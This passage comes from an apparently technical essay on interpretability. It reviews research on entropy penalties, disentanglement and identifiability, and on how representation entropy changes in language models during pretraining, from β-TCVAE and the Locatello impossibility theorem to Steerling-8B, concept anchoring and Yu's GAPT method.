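The first part is the information that the latent variables carry about the image. The second is the total correlation, TC(z) = Σⱼ H(zⱼ) − H(z), which is zero only when the variables are independent. For two variables it equals their mutual information, so the 0.211-bit difference between the scrambled and legible codes in the earlier two-neuron example was total correlation. The third part measures how far each variable, taken alone, departs from its reference distribution. A β-VAE multiplies all three parts by β.

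Chen, Li and colleagues used this split in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) to build the β-TCVAE, which can weight the three parts separately. They got better results when they varied only the weight on total correlation and left the other two at 1, according to *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020). Kim and Mnih independently proposed an equivalent penalty in 2018, under the name FactorVAE, and argued that penalizing I(x;z) is neither necessary nor desirable for disentanglement. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) describes whether that term helps as still controversial.

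This was a modern form of Barlow's minimum-entropy program, with a reconstruction loss to keep the information and a penalty to make the elements independent. Early results were encouraging. Chen and colleagues reported a strong relation between low total correlation and disentanglement, and described their method as fairly robust to random initialization.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) checked such claims on a much larger scale in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They trained more than 12,000 models using six methods (including the β-VAE, the β-TCVAE and FactorVAE) on seven data sets. For each method and data set, they used six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength. All models had the same architecture, optimizer and number of latent variables (ten).

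They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement, all of which compare the latent variables with the known factors. One of them, the mutual information gap, takes the two latent variables that carry the most information about a factor and divides the difference between their amounts by the factor's entropy. For example, if a factor has 2 bits of entropy, and the top two variables carry 1.5 and 0.3 bits about it, the gap is (1.5 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.6. If the top two variables carry equal amounts, the gap is zero.

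The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. In many cases, a run with a good seed and a bad penalty strength scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength. No method was consistently best, and no rule for setting the penalty strength worked across data sets. However, the study tested only six penalty strengths per method, chosen in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values.

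Some of the models did separate the factors well, but they were hard to identify without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried using reconstruction loss, the KL term and total correlation to pick them out, and found no clear pattern. They also tried choosing settings on one data set and using them on another. When only the seed changed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the measure changed as well.

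I think the most worrying result for entropy penalties is that as the penalty grew, the total correlation of the encoder's means generally rose, even though that of the sampled values generally fell, as intended. Researchers usually use the means as the representation. The exception to this rise was a method that penalizes correlations between the means directly.

Noise can produce such a gap. Suppose the means of two variables are always equal, at +0.1 for half of the images and −0.1 for the rest, and the encoder adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each. The means then have a correlation of 1, but the sampled values have a correlation of only about 0.01, so a penalty on the sampled values has almost no correlation to remove.

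The disentanglement measures also have problems. Five of the six correlated with one another, strongly on some data sets but only mildly on others. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures do not always agree on which models are disentangled. Higher scores also did not reliably mean that a classifier could learn the factors from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues did not ask people to interpret the variables, and they list interpretability among the possible benefits they did not test.

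### The impossibility theorem

The same paper contains a proof that no amount of tuning could have turned these methods into a general solution. Suppose that two independent factors, brightness z₁ and size z₂, generate a set of images, and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These are also independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A decoder that first converts u back into z and then draws the image produces exactly the same images with the same frequencies. But changing only the brightness now changes both variables, and so does changing only the size. Nobody can tell from the images alone whether z or u generated them.

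One might suspect that this works only because a two-dimensional normal distribution looks the same from every angle. The theorem covers any number of independent factors above one, provided that they have a probability density. The proof has four steps:

1. Convert each factor to its percentile, which gives independent uniform variables.
2. Convert the percentiles to normal variables.
3. Rotate these with a matrix that has no zero entries, so that every new variable depends on every old one.
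4. Convert the results back to percentiles and then to the factors' original distributions.

For example, suppose brightness is at the 90th percentile and size at the 50th. As normal variables, they are 1.28 and 0. Mixing them as above gives two new variables that both equal 0.91, which is the 82nd percentile. If size alone then rises to the 90th percentile, the new variables move to the 97th and the 50th. Over the whole data set, the new variables are still independent of each other and have the same distributions as brightness and size. The proof allows infinitely many rotations, so there are infinitely many such pairs of variables.

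The tangled variables have the same joint distribution as the original ones, so any penalty that depends only on this distribution has the same value for both. These penalties include joint entropy, the sum of the individual entropies, and total correlation.

The theorem rules out a method that recovers the factors from unlabeled observations no matter what process generated them. As Locatello and colleagues acknowledge, a method could still succeed on a particular kind of data. They conclude that success requires inductive biases, which are preferences for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The model needs these biases to settle on one solution, and they must suit the data for that solution to be right.

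The proof also assumes independent, continuous factors. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but do not prove one. Concepts in text are often discrete and correlated, so the theorem does not directly apply to language models. Correlation can make an entropy penalty work less well, as in the earlier example with past tense and narrative, where the scrambled code had the lower total entropy.

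### Assumptions that restore the answer

Factors are identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine them, apart from harmless differences such as order or scale. Real images and architectures carry biases, such as the encoder's independent noise, which can favor some layouts over others. This bias may explain why some seeds did well, but the study gives little reason to rely on it to favor the right layout.

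Several stronger assumptions eliminate the rotated alternative in the two-variable example.

**Linear mixing of non-normal factors.** If the decoder can only add up multiples of the factors, it cannot perform the proof's nonlinear conversions. Suppose brightness and size are uniform between −1 and 1, and we rotate them as before. When u₁ reaches its maximum of √2, both factors must equal 1, so u₂ is 0. The rotated variables are therefore dependent, and a search for independent variables would reject them. Linear independent component analysis, which Comon formalized in 1994, relies on this dependence.

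**Sparsity.** Suppose each factor is absent (exactly zero) 90% of the time, independently of the other, and varies in strength when present. The original pair then averages 0.2 nonzero variables per image. After the rotation, both variables are nonzero whenever either factor is present, which happens 19% of the time, so the average rises to 0.38. A preference for fewer nonzero variables therefore selects the original pair.

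**Several environments.** Suppose a second set of images comes from an environment where brightness varies twice as much and size varies as before. The original variables are still independent there, but the rotated ones have a correlation of 0.6, so requiring independence in both environments rules out the rotated ones. Data with a time structure can help in a similar way. Locatello and colleagues single out this setting as promising because of identifiability results by Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016).

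If a person labels two images as differing only in brightness, that pair alone shows which direction represents brightness, because under the rotated code both variables change between the two images.

Any of these assumptions can be false. Sparsity is probably the most natural one for text, since any passage is about very few of the things a text could be about, but a low-entropy representation does not have to be sparse in this sense.

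### Identifiability in language models

The theorem by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, is a partial identifiability result for language models. It limits how badly ordinary training can scramble concepts, because the mixture is approximately linear rather than an arbitrary nonlinear function. This is a much better starting point than the one in the Locatello theorem.

The result depends on three conditions. The model's output vectors for different next tokens must be varied enough to span the representation space. The text so far must nearly determine the concepts, so that the conditional entropy H(concepts | text) is close to zero. The distribution of concepts must also differ only slightly from one next token to another. I find the second condition the most demanding, because the topic of a passage that opens with "She walked to the bank" can stay unclear for a while.

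Even when all three hold, many unmixings fit the same representations, and the ambiguity gets worse if there are more concepts than dimensions. Assuming that concepts are independent can't resolve this ambiguity, because the model allows them to depend on one another. Liu and colleagues therefore assume sparsity, meaning that only a few concepts are active in any one context. They impose it on the probabilities rather than their logarithms, because a log-probability of zero means a concept is certainly present.

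They tested 12 versions of the resulting method on Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models and reported advantages over SAEs, including on a task spanning 113 data sets. But they warned that with limited data, several sparse solutions may fit equally well, and some may capture noise. The method unmixes concepts in a model that has already been trained, so these results don't show that a penalty during training would give the concepts separate neurons.

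### Labels for 33,000 concepts

The most direct way around the problem is to tell the model what the concepts are. Guide Labs did this for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that learns to fill in masked tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The team first needed labels for an entire training corpus. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had a language model attach free-form tags to each. They then grouped the tags into more than 33,000 named concepts and trained an annotator to find these concepts in other text.

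Between the main network and the output stage sits a concept module, which splits each token's hidden state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The known part k is a sum of learned vectors, one for each labeled concept, each weighted by how active its concept is. The unknown part u has the same form but uses a much larger set of unlabeled concepts. The residual ε is what remains. The output stage is linear, so the score of each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the residual.

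Training combines the prediction loss with three others. The concept loss compares the activity of the known concepts with the labels. Each label marks a concept as present somewhere in a chunk but not where, so the loss uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once. If the activities at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what the labeled concepts do not capture. The independence loss penalizes covariance between the known and unknown parts.

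The independence loss resembles a total correlation penalty, but it solves a much easier problem. The labels already fix the meaning of the known part, so the loss only has to keep the unknown part from duplicating it.

A labeled concept can still carry information beyond its label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. To discourage this, during training they replace the predicted known part with one computed from the true labels, always at first and less often later. Training on the prediction loss is then less likely to put extra information into the known concepts.

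They trained language models of various sizes with and without the concept module, using computation that spanned three orders of magnitude. The module made prediction slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation.

With more computation, the models also predicted the labeled concepts more accurately, separated the known and unknown parts more cleanly, and relied less on the residual. These improvements are weak evidence that the variables have become easier for people to understand, because the training losses reward much the same things. A fourth measure, how closely the concept vectors match human-meaningful labels, is somewhat more informative. Madsen and colleagues also ran a study of whether the concept names make sense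 to people, which tests the library rather than what the model's variables encode.

The labels may also be loose. When Madsen and colleagues checked their annotations, they counted a tag or concept as correct if it scored at least 2 out of 5 for relevance, meaning it was at least minimally present in the text. The unknown concepts have no labels, and the losses depend on their sum, not on how that sum divides among them, so the identifiability problem returns for this part of the model.

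### Anchoring one concept

Labeling a trillion tokens is expensive, and a researcher may care about only a handful of concepts. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tried to fix a single concept, "red", in place with very few labels. Their models were tiny autoencoders that compress a color, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five latent variables and then rebuild it.

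The network scales each latent vector z to length 1. A separation term in the loss pushes different colors apart by penalizing the 100th power of the cosine between their vectors. This penalty is large only when the vectors are nearly parallel. A cosine of 0.99 gives 0.37, while a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.00003. An anchor term, 1 − z·v, pulls examples labeled "red" toward a direction v chosen in advance, here the first latent variable.

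This addresses the rotation problem. Rotating all the latent vectors leaves the separation term unchanged, and the decoder can undo the rotation, so only the anchor term changes. With one anchor, the other directions can still rotate among themselves, which is harmless if red is the only concept that matters.

On average, 83 of 96,064 training examples had the label, or about 0.09%. The labels were noisy, since even pure red received one only 8% of the time. To test the result, Fraser and Wielopolski removed red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the red direction from a color's latent vector while the model runs. Ablation permanently sets the weights of the first latent variable to zero. They did this in a model with only attracting terms ("anchored") and in one that also had terms pushing all examples away from the red variable ("isolated"). The table gives the increase in mean squared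 reconstruction error.

| Color | Anchored, suppression | Anchored, ablation | Isolated, suppression | Isolated, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, gray, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For comparison, replacing red with middle gray would give an error of 0.25, and replacing it with a random color would give 0.33 on average, so both methods removed red almost completely. But in the anchored model, ablation also destroyed cyan, because the model had stored cyan, the opposite of red, at the negative end of the same variable. Reserving a variable for one concept required the extra repelling terms, since placing the concept there did not keep others out.

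These figures come from the best of 60 training runs for each design. R² measures how well the damage to each color tracked its similarity to red, with 1 being perfect. Across all runs, it averaged 0.95 (standard deviation 0.02) for suppression in the anchored design and 0.86 (standard deviation 0.15) for ablation in the isolated design. The method also needed hand-tuned schedules that changed the weights of the loss terms during training, and Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed weights that worked well.

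Color is an unusually easy case. An earlier post on the project, *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, points out that color has few dimensions and that the distances between colors are clear, while text is much harder to label for a concept such as deception. In a transformer, information can also bypass an anchored layer through the residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward unchanged. Fraser and Wielopolski name models about the size of GPT-2 as the next target and leave open how many labels and anchors such a model would need.

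## What happens to entropy in ordinary pretraining

An experiment with an entropy penalty needs a baseline, an otherwise identical model trained without the penalty, so it helps to know how entropy changes in ordinary pretraining. Ordinary models can also provide indirect evidence, because if compression produces concepts, the more compressed models and layers should contain clearer ones.

### Expansion and compression in OLMo2

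Conklin and colleagues used soft entropy to track OLMo2, a family of open language models, through training, using the intermediate checkpoints its developers released. They studied the versions with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters (1B, 7B and 32B) on 10,000 samples of C4, a large crawl of the web.

They estimated two quantities, averaged over layers. Complexity is I(X;Z), the information that a token's representation carries about the text up to and including that token. Expressivity is I(Y;Z), the information it carries about the text that follows. They included text beyond the next token because later predictions also depend on the representation, through attention, and so help shape it during training.

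Most long contexts occur only once, so X and Y are cut down to between one and four tokens. For complexity with one token, all representations of the same token, such as "bank", form a group. Complexity is the soft entropy of all representations together minus the average soft entropy within groups. If the total is 0.90 and the average within groups is 0.80, complexity is 0.10. With two tokens, "river bank" and "central bank" become separate groups. The four-token estimates are noisy because few four-token sequences recur often enough.

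The 7B model went through two phases. Expressivity rose first, then complexity fell over most of the training run. The change came roughly when the prediction loss began to level off. With one token of context, expressivity held steady during the second phase, but with three or four tokens it fell along with complexity. Conklin and colleagues suspect that the two fell together because longer stretches of preceding and following text are statistically similar, so a model can hardly compress one without the other. The two phases also appeared on exam questions and on a data set of human preferences.

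They measure how good the compression is by the ratio of expressivity to complexity, which they call optimality. At a ratio of 1, everything the representation retains about the preceding text helps to predict what follows. They treat this as the information bottleneck's limit, but acknowledge that the true limit, which they could compute only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, may require more complexity than expressivity. The ratio cannot exceed 1 if the representation depends only on X, but this bound may not hold when X is a single token, because a transformer's representation also depends on earlier tokens. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing models than for showing that any of them is optimally compressed.

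The 32B model followed the same path as the 7B model. The 1B model completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the limit. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity. SmolLM2 1.7B, trained on 11 trillion tokens, also failed to approach the limit. In the Pythia family, however, the 1.4B model compressed while the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training. Both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens, 7.5% of OLMo2 1B's total, so Conklin and colleagues consider the larger one undertrained. The balance between model size and data seems to matter, so a researcher testing a penalty on a small model cannot assume that the same model trained without the penalty will compress.

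Complexity can also fall while total entropy stays the same. If total entropy stays at 0.90 while the average within groups rises from 0.80 to 0.84, complexity drops from 0.10 to 0.06. The representations are as varied overall as before, but each token's representation varies more with its context. Something like this may well be part of what happens, since in the larger OLMo2 models a smaller share of the information was about the current token, and a larger share about its context, than in the 1B model. An entropy penalty acts on total entropy, so the second phase doesn't show what effects the penalty would have.

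### Compression and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families with their average scores on six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The first three rows of the table use one token of context.

| Measure | Rank correlation with average score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 | 0.006 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 | 0.575 |
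| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 | below 0.001 |
| Preference information | 0.76 | 0.001 or lower |

Preference information measures how much a representation reveals about whether an answer is the one human raters preferred. It is computed from pairs of answers to the same prompt.

A correlation of 0.52 accounts for about 27% of the variance in the models' ranks. Models in one family often share data and design, so the 47 models provide fewer than 47 independent observations. Better training might also improve both benchmark scores and compression without one causing the other. Conklin and colleagues suggest using the ratio to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, but they leave testing this to future work. Their ICLR 2026 abstract makes a narrower claim than the full paper, namely that compression and the information present predict scores on one benchmark,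 MMLU-Pro.

The highest correlation in the table is for preference information, which measures which information a model has. Models with more of it tend to score better. Even this result is hard to interpret, because raters often preferred answers that were more correct or relevant. Preference information also predicted scores on the instruction-following benchmark (correlation 0.39), while the compression ratio did not (0.07).

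These correlations concern the quality of answers. Conklin and colleagues did not test whether neurons or directions in the more compressed models correspond to concepts that a person can name. They call their method an approach to interpretability, but they mean describing a model as a whole, as opposed to studying its individual parts. Because soft entropy is insensitive to rotation, a model could have an excellent ratio and no interpretable neurons.

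### Entropy from layer to layer

Averaging over layers hides large differences between them. Skean and colleagues found that matrix-based entropy in Pythia 410M drops sharply in the middle layers, and that this drop deepens during training. Entropy stayed much flatter in Mamba 370M, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention.

They suspect that the middle layers of transformers discard irrelevant detail. For Llama3-8B, they report a correlation of −0.43 between entropy in these layers and performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but they found no such relationship for Mamba2-8B. Llama3-8B answered 64% of the questions correctly. Mamba2-8B answered only 27%, and guessing among four options would give 25%, so it had little above-chance performance that could correlate with entropy.

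Middle layers often provide better representations than the last layer for tasks such as classifying or clustering texts. Across 32 such tasks, Pythia 410M averaged 53.3% with its best layer and 49.8% with its last. The entropy dip may not explain this gain, because Mamba 130M gained slightly more, going from 46.9% to 50.9%, and the larger Mamba has a flat entropy profile. If that profile is typical of the family, middle layers can be better without a dip.

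Skean and colleagues also found that, on a set of medical prompts, the middle-layer entropies of transformers formed two separate groups. Prompt length, semantic complexity and overlap with the training data did not explain the split, which makes it harder to interpret low entropy as a sign of conceptual content.

*Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025; later published at ICLR 2026) reports a different profile. In Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, entropy fell over the first three layers and then gradually rose through layer 32. The pattern was the same on web, Wikipedia, legal and medical text. The paper shrinks models by removing the blocks that add the least entropy. Llama3.1-8B kept about 96% of its average benchmark score after losing 12 of its 32 attention blocks, but an existing method based on cosine similarity achieved exactly the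 same scores at that setting.

Differences between the estimators probably explain much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues used bins and a nearest-neighbor method, which estimates entropy from the distances between vectors. Like differential entropy, a nearest-neighbor estimate rises if every activation doubles, whereas matrix-based entropy does not change. Token vectors tend to grow longer in later transformer layers, so unless the researchers rescaled the activations first, the nearest-neighbor estimate could rise with depth even if the vectors kept the same arrangement.

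The pruning experiments also suggest that the choice of estimator matters. When Yang and colleagues used a third estimator, Rényi entropy, the pruned models performed much worse. Because the method removes the lowest-ranked blocks, this estimator must have ranked the same model's blocks differently. But the studies also used different models and texts, so a clean comparison would apply both kinds of estimator to the same layers and prompts.

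### How one long vector can produce the dip

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) attributes the dip in matrix-based entropy to the unusually long vector of a single token. Many models place a special marker at the start of every text. In the middle layers, the vector for this first token can become hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. Many attention heads then direct most of their attention to this token, although it carries little meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

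The link to entropy follows from a short calculation. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. The squared lengths along that direction then add up to M + αR, so the largest eigenvalue of the inner-product matrix is at least that large. With c = M/R, its share of the total is at least

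p = (c + α)/(c + 1).

As M grows, p approaches 1 and the entropy approaches zero, whatever the other tokens are doing.

Suppose a text has 512 tokens, whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The entropy is log₂ 512, or 9 bits. If the first vector becomes 1,000 times longer, M is 1,000,000, R is 511, and the first direction accounts for 99.95% of the total. The entropy falls to 0.011 bits, although the other 511 vectors have not changed. Subtracting the average vector hardly changes the entropy, because the first token's vector remains far longer than the rest.

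Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models on 7,500 math problems. Changes in the length of the first token's vector from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. In Pythia 410M, the upper limit they derived for entropy nearly matched the measured entropy in the compressed layers. The other tokens' alignment with the first one contributed little.

They also tested this directly in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. That token's vector then stayed within about twice the length of the others, the attention sinks disappeared, and entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation because the intervention changed only one contribution to one token. Some other models develop long vectors in several stages, and in those models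 the dip in entropy disappeared completely only when the researchers removed every stage.

Little about this kind of low entropy suggests conceptual order. The first token's long vector appears at the same layer whatever the text is about (layer 5 in Pythia 410M, for example). It also appears early in training, around step 1,000 of 143,000 in Pythia 410M and 6.9B. Conklin and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B's representations were still expanding late in training. Their measure, soft entropy, scales every vector to length 1, so the first token counts no more than any other. The same model can therefore look compressed or uncompressed depending on the estimator.

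Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the dip as a stage of processing rather than an artifact. In their account, early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it, and late layers refine it for the next prediction. They trained linear classifiers on each layer's activations and found that accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where compression is strongest. Next-token predictions, however, kept improving up to the last layer. The researchers argue that compression concentrates high-level features in a few dimensions, which makes them easy for a classifier to find.

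That may be true, but the calculation above does not support it. One long vector lowers the entropy of the whole set even if the remaining tokens occupy as many directions as before. To test the argument, a researcher could shorten the first token's vector and check whether the classifiers get worse. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) also reports a result that fits poorly with the argument. In Evo, a model of DNA sequences, activation sizes jump and the representations compress at the same layer, 11, but the paper recommends extracting representations from layer 10, just before compression fully sets in.

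A model could satisfy a penalty on matrix-based entropy by lengthening one uninformative token vector, which ordinary models already do. Leaving the first token out of the calculation would prevent the most obvious form of this. Scaling all token vectors to the same length would be safer, because some models also produce very large activations on other tokens, such as punctuation.

### Comparing model clusters with human categories

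*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares models' compression with the concepts that people use, which the studies above do not. It uses data from three classic psychology studies, published between 1973 and 1978, that cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. The data include ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. A later revision of the paper covers more than 40 models.

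Shani and colleagues first tested whether models group the items as people do. They clustered each model's item vectors with k-means, which seeks to minimize the squared distances between vectors and their cluster centers. They then compared the clusters with people's groupings using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

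The scores for input-layer vectors, taken before the model processes any context, are less clear. The main text gives an average of about 0.45, but every value in the appendix table is below 0.3, and BERT-large scores between 0.16 and 0.27 depending on the data set. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the claim that models broadly share human categories is better supported for the best layers than for the input layer.

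The models matched human judgments of typicality less well. For most models that generate text, the correlation between human typicality ratings and the similarity of an item's vector to its category's vector was below 0.15 at the input layer. BERT-large reached 0.38 on one data set. The layers that best separated the categories usually matched the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

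To compare compression, Shani and colleagues defined a score for any way of dividing the items X into groups C:

L = I(X;C) + β · (average squared distance from each item to its group's center).

The first term is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. For eight items in two groups of four, that is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The second term, called distortion, is low when the items in a group have similar vectors. The paper sets β to 1 and treats a lower L as a better balance between compression and meaning.

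The human categories had higher L than the clusters from every model, and also higher entropy. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that preserve nuance and allow flexible reasoning.

The comparison favors the models because K-means looks for groups with low distortion, and distortion is one of the two terms in the score. The psychology data contain ratings rather than vectors, so the distances within human categories presumably also come from a model's vectors. Suppose a model places salmon, trout, whale and cow on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 6. K-means groups the whale with the fish, which gives an L of 0.81 + 0.50 = 1.31. A person who knows that whales are mammals groups it with the cow, for an L of 1.00 + 2.13 = 3.13. The person's grouping scores worse because it uses knowledge that the distances don't reflect, so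 the higher L doesn't show that the person compresses less.

The score L also depends on the size of the vectors. Doubling them quadruples the distortion and leaves the first term unchanged, so differences in L between models may partly reflect vector size unless the researchers normalize the vectors. Among 13 instruction-tuned models, Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between L and MMLU scores (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). They do not claim that their measures capture all of human conceptual thinking.

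They also followed OLMo-7B, a predecessor of the OLMo2 models, through 57 checkpoints. Agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. It then improved only slowly, while the best agreement shifted from layer 29 to layer 23. Most of the human-like grouping therefore formed before the long reorganization that the researchers associate with more efficient encoding.

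One result is more encouraging for the idea that compression and human concepts go together. Encoders such as BERT, which read a whole text instead of predicting it token by token, had lower L than the text-generating models and also agreed better with human categories. This held when Shani and colleagues compared model families with matched training data. If compression always lost meaning, the models with the lowest L should have matched people worst. But the two kinds of model differ in much more than compression, and even clusters that matched human categories perfectly would not show what individual neurons represent.

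## Penalizing matrix-based entropy while pretraining a GPT model

Yu (2025), in *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization*, pretrained a small GPT model with a penalty on matrix-based entropy, the eigenvalue measure that one long token vector can push close to zero. The model predicted new web text better than one trained without the penalty, and its entropy was about 70% lower in the penalized layers. Yu aimed to improve generalization (performance on data outside the training set), so the paper does not test whether people can interpret the resulting representations. It does show how the simplest version of this training fails.

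### The objective and the plain penalty

Yu's objective, Information Bottleneck Language Modeling, is to

minimize Σ H(R_l) over all layers l, subject to optimal prediction of the next token,

where R_l is the representation at layer l. Under this constraint, no reduction in entropy can justify a worse prediction. A weighted penalty works differently. Suppose model A has a prediction loss of 3.00 and a total entropy of 8, while model B has a loss of 3.01 and an entropy of 2. The constrained objective rules out B. With a penalty weight λ of 0.01, the total losses are 3.08 for A and 3.03 for B, so training favors B.

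Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on real text, so training can only approximate the constraint. The obvious approximation is to add λ times the matrix-based entropy to the prediction loss. Yu reports that this often led to collapse. The paper gives no value for λ, so it is unclear whether a smaller one would have worked.

Matrix-based entropy probably makes collapse easy, because a model could learn to add one large shared vector to every token long before it learns anything subtle about text. This shortcut can also do damage, because most transformers rescale each token vector before the next block processes it. In the earlier example, a shared vector of length 10 left two tokens √2 apart. Rescaling the token vectors to length 1 leaves them only 0.14 apart, so the next block works with differences a tenth as large.

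### Alternating phases

Yu's alternative came from observing ordinary pretraining. Yu measured the cosine between the gradient of the prediction loss and the gradient of matrix-based entropy, both taken with respect to the model's weights. When the cosine is positive, a small step that improves prediction also lowers entropy. The cosine kept switching between positive and negative while entropy drifted downward overall. Yu named this pattern the memorization–compression cycle, using "memorization" to mean reducing the training loss.

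The evidence for a cycle is weak. Two unrelated gradients in millions of dimensions have a cosine close to zero, and its sign changes from batch to batch, so oscillation around zero supports a cycle only if it differs from what chance would produce. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes slower changes during ordinary pretraining. Models get better at reproducing short phrases from the training data in an "entropy-seeking" phase, and most of their improvement on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, comes in a "compression-seeking" phase. These phases fit Yu's labels, but they are long and follow one another in sequence rather than constantly alternating.

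Yu's training algorithm, Gated Phase Transition (GAPT), makes the alternation explicit:

1. In the memorization phase, train on the prediction loss alone and keep track of its lowest value.
2. If the loss stops improving on that value for a set number of steps, start the compression phase, which adds the matrix-based entropy of chosen layers to the loss.
3. Return to memorization when entropy stops falling, or earlier if the prediction loss rises too far above its reference value.

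The early exit protects the model from collapse by removing the penalty once the loss rises more than a set tolerance above a reference value. How much damage the penalty can do before then depends on the reference, which the paper leaves unclear. The text describes it as the global minimum of the loss, but the pseudocode resets it when compression starts. Suppose the lowest loss so far is 3.35, the current loss is 3.41 and the tolerance is 0.05. If the reference is the global minimum, compression ends immediately. If it resets to 3.41, compression can continue until the loss passes 3.46, and such increases could add up over many cycles.

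### Results on web text

In the main experiment, Yu trained a 12-layer GPT on 0.73 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and penalized layers 2 to 9. The loss on held-out text was 3.31 with ordinary training and 3.15 with GAPT, a reduction of 4.8%. With losses in nats, this means that the penalized model gave the correct next token about 1.17 times the probability, on geometric average, that the ordinary model did.

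The paper reports no random seeds or error bars, so it may compare only one run of each kind, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Yu used Modded-NanoGPT, an open project whose contributors compete to train a GPT-2-sized model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. *QGate*, an independent project on attention gating, cites a mean loss of 3.2791 and a spread of 0.0019 over 80 runs of one record-setting Modded-NanoGPT version. Yu's gap of 0.16 is more than 80 times that spread.

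Differences in tuning or in the number of training steps could still account for it. *QGate* shows how much the baseline can matter. Its learned gate lowered the loss by 0.08 on a plain GPT-2-sized model but raised it by 0.03 on a heavily optimized one. Yu's baseline of 3.31 is close to the competition's target, so it is less likely to be badly weak.

An improvement of 0.16 would be very large by the competition's standards. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists ten machine-learning changes behind a series of records in 2025, and none of them is an entropy penalty. This is only weak evidence against GAPT, because contributors may never have tried it, and because the competition counts running time and computing eigenvalues for eight layers is slow.

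The experiment also lacks a control for the schedule. GAPT changes the training loss repeatedly, and training an otherwise identical model with some other regularizer switched on and off at the same steps would show whether the improvement came from lowering entropy.

The entropy results are easier to interpret as an effective number of directions. If k directions carry equal shares of the squared length, the entropy is ln k, so raising e to the power of the entropy gives k. The last two columns of the table use this conversion, assuming natural logarithms.

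| Layer | Entropy, baseline | Entropy, GAPT | Reduction | Effective directions, baseline | Effective directions, GAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.531 | 0.229 | 57% | 1.70 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.504 | 0.222 | 56% | 1.66 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.609 | 0.147 | 76% | 1.84 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.527 | 0.128 | 76% | 1.69 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 0.268 | 0.073 | 73% | 1.31 | 1.08 |
| 7 | 0.311 | 0.034 | 89% | 1.36 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 0.247 | 0.048 | 80% | 1.28 | 1.05 |
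| 9 | 0.127 | 0.054 | 57% | 1.14 | 1.06 |

The average reduction is 70.5%. The abstract gives 50%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the four unpenalized layers had stayed the same, the average reduction over all 12 layers would be 47%, so the abstract's figure may be for the whole model.

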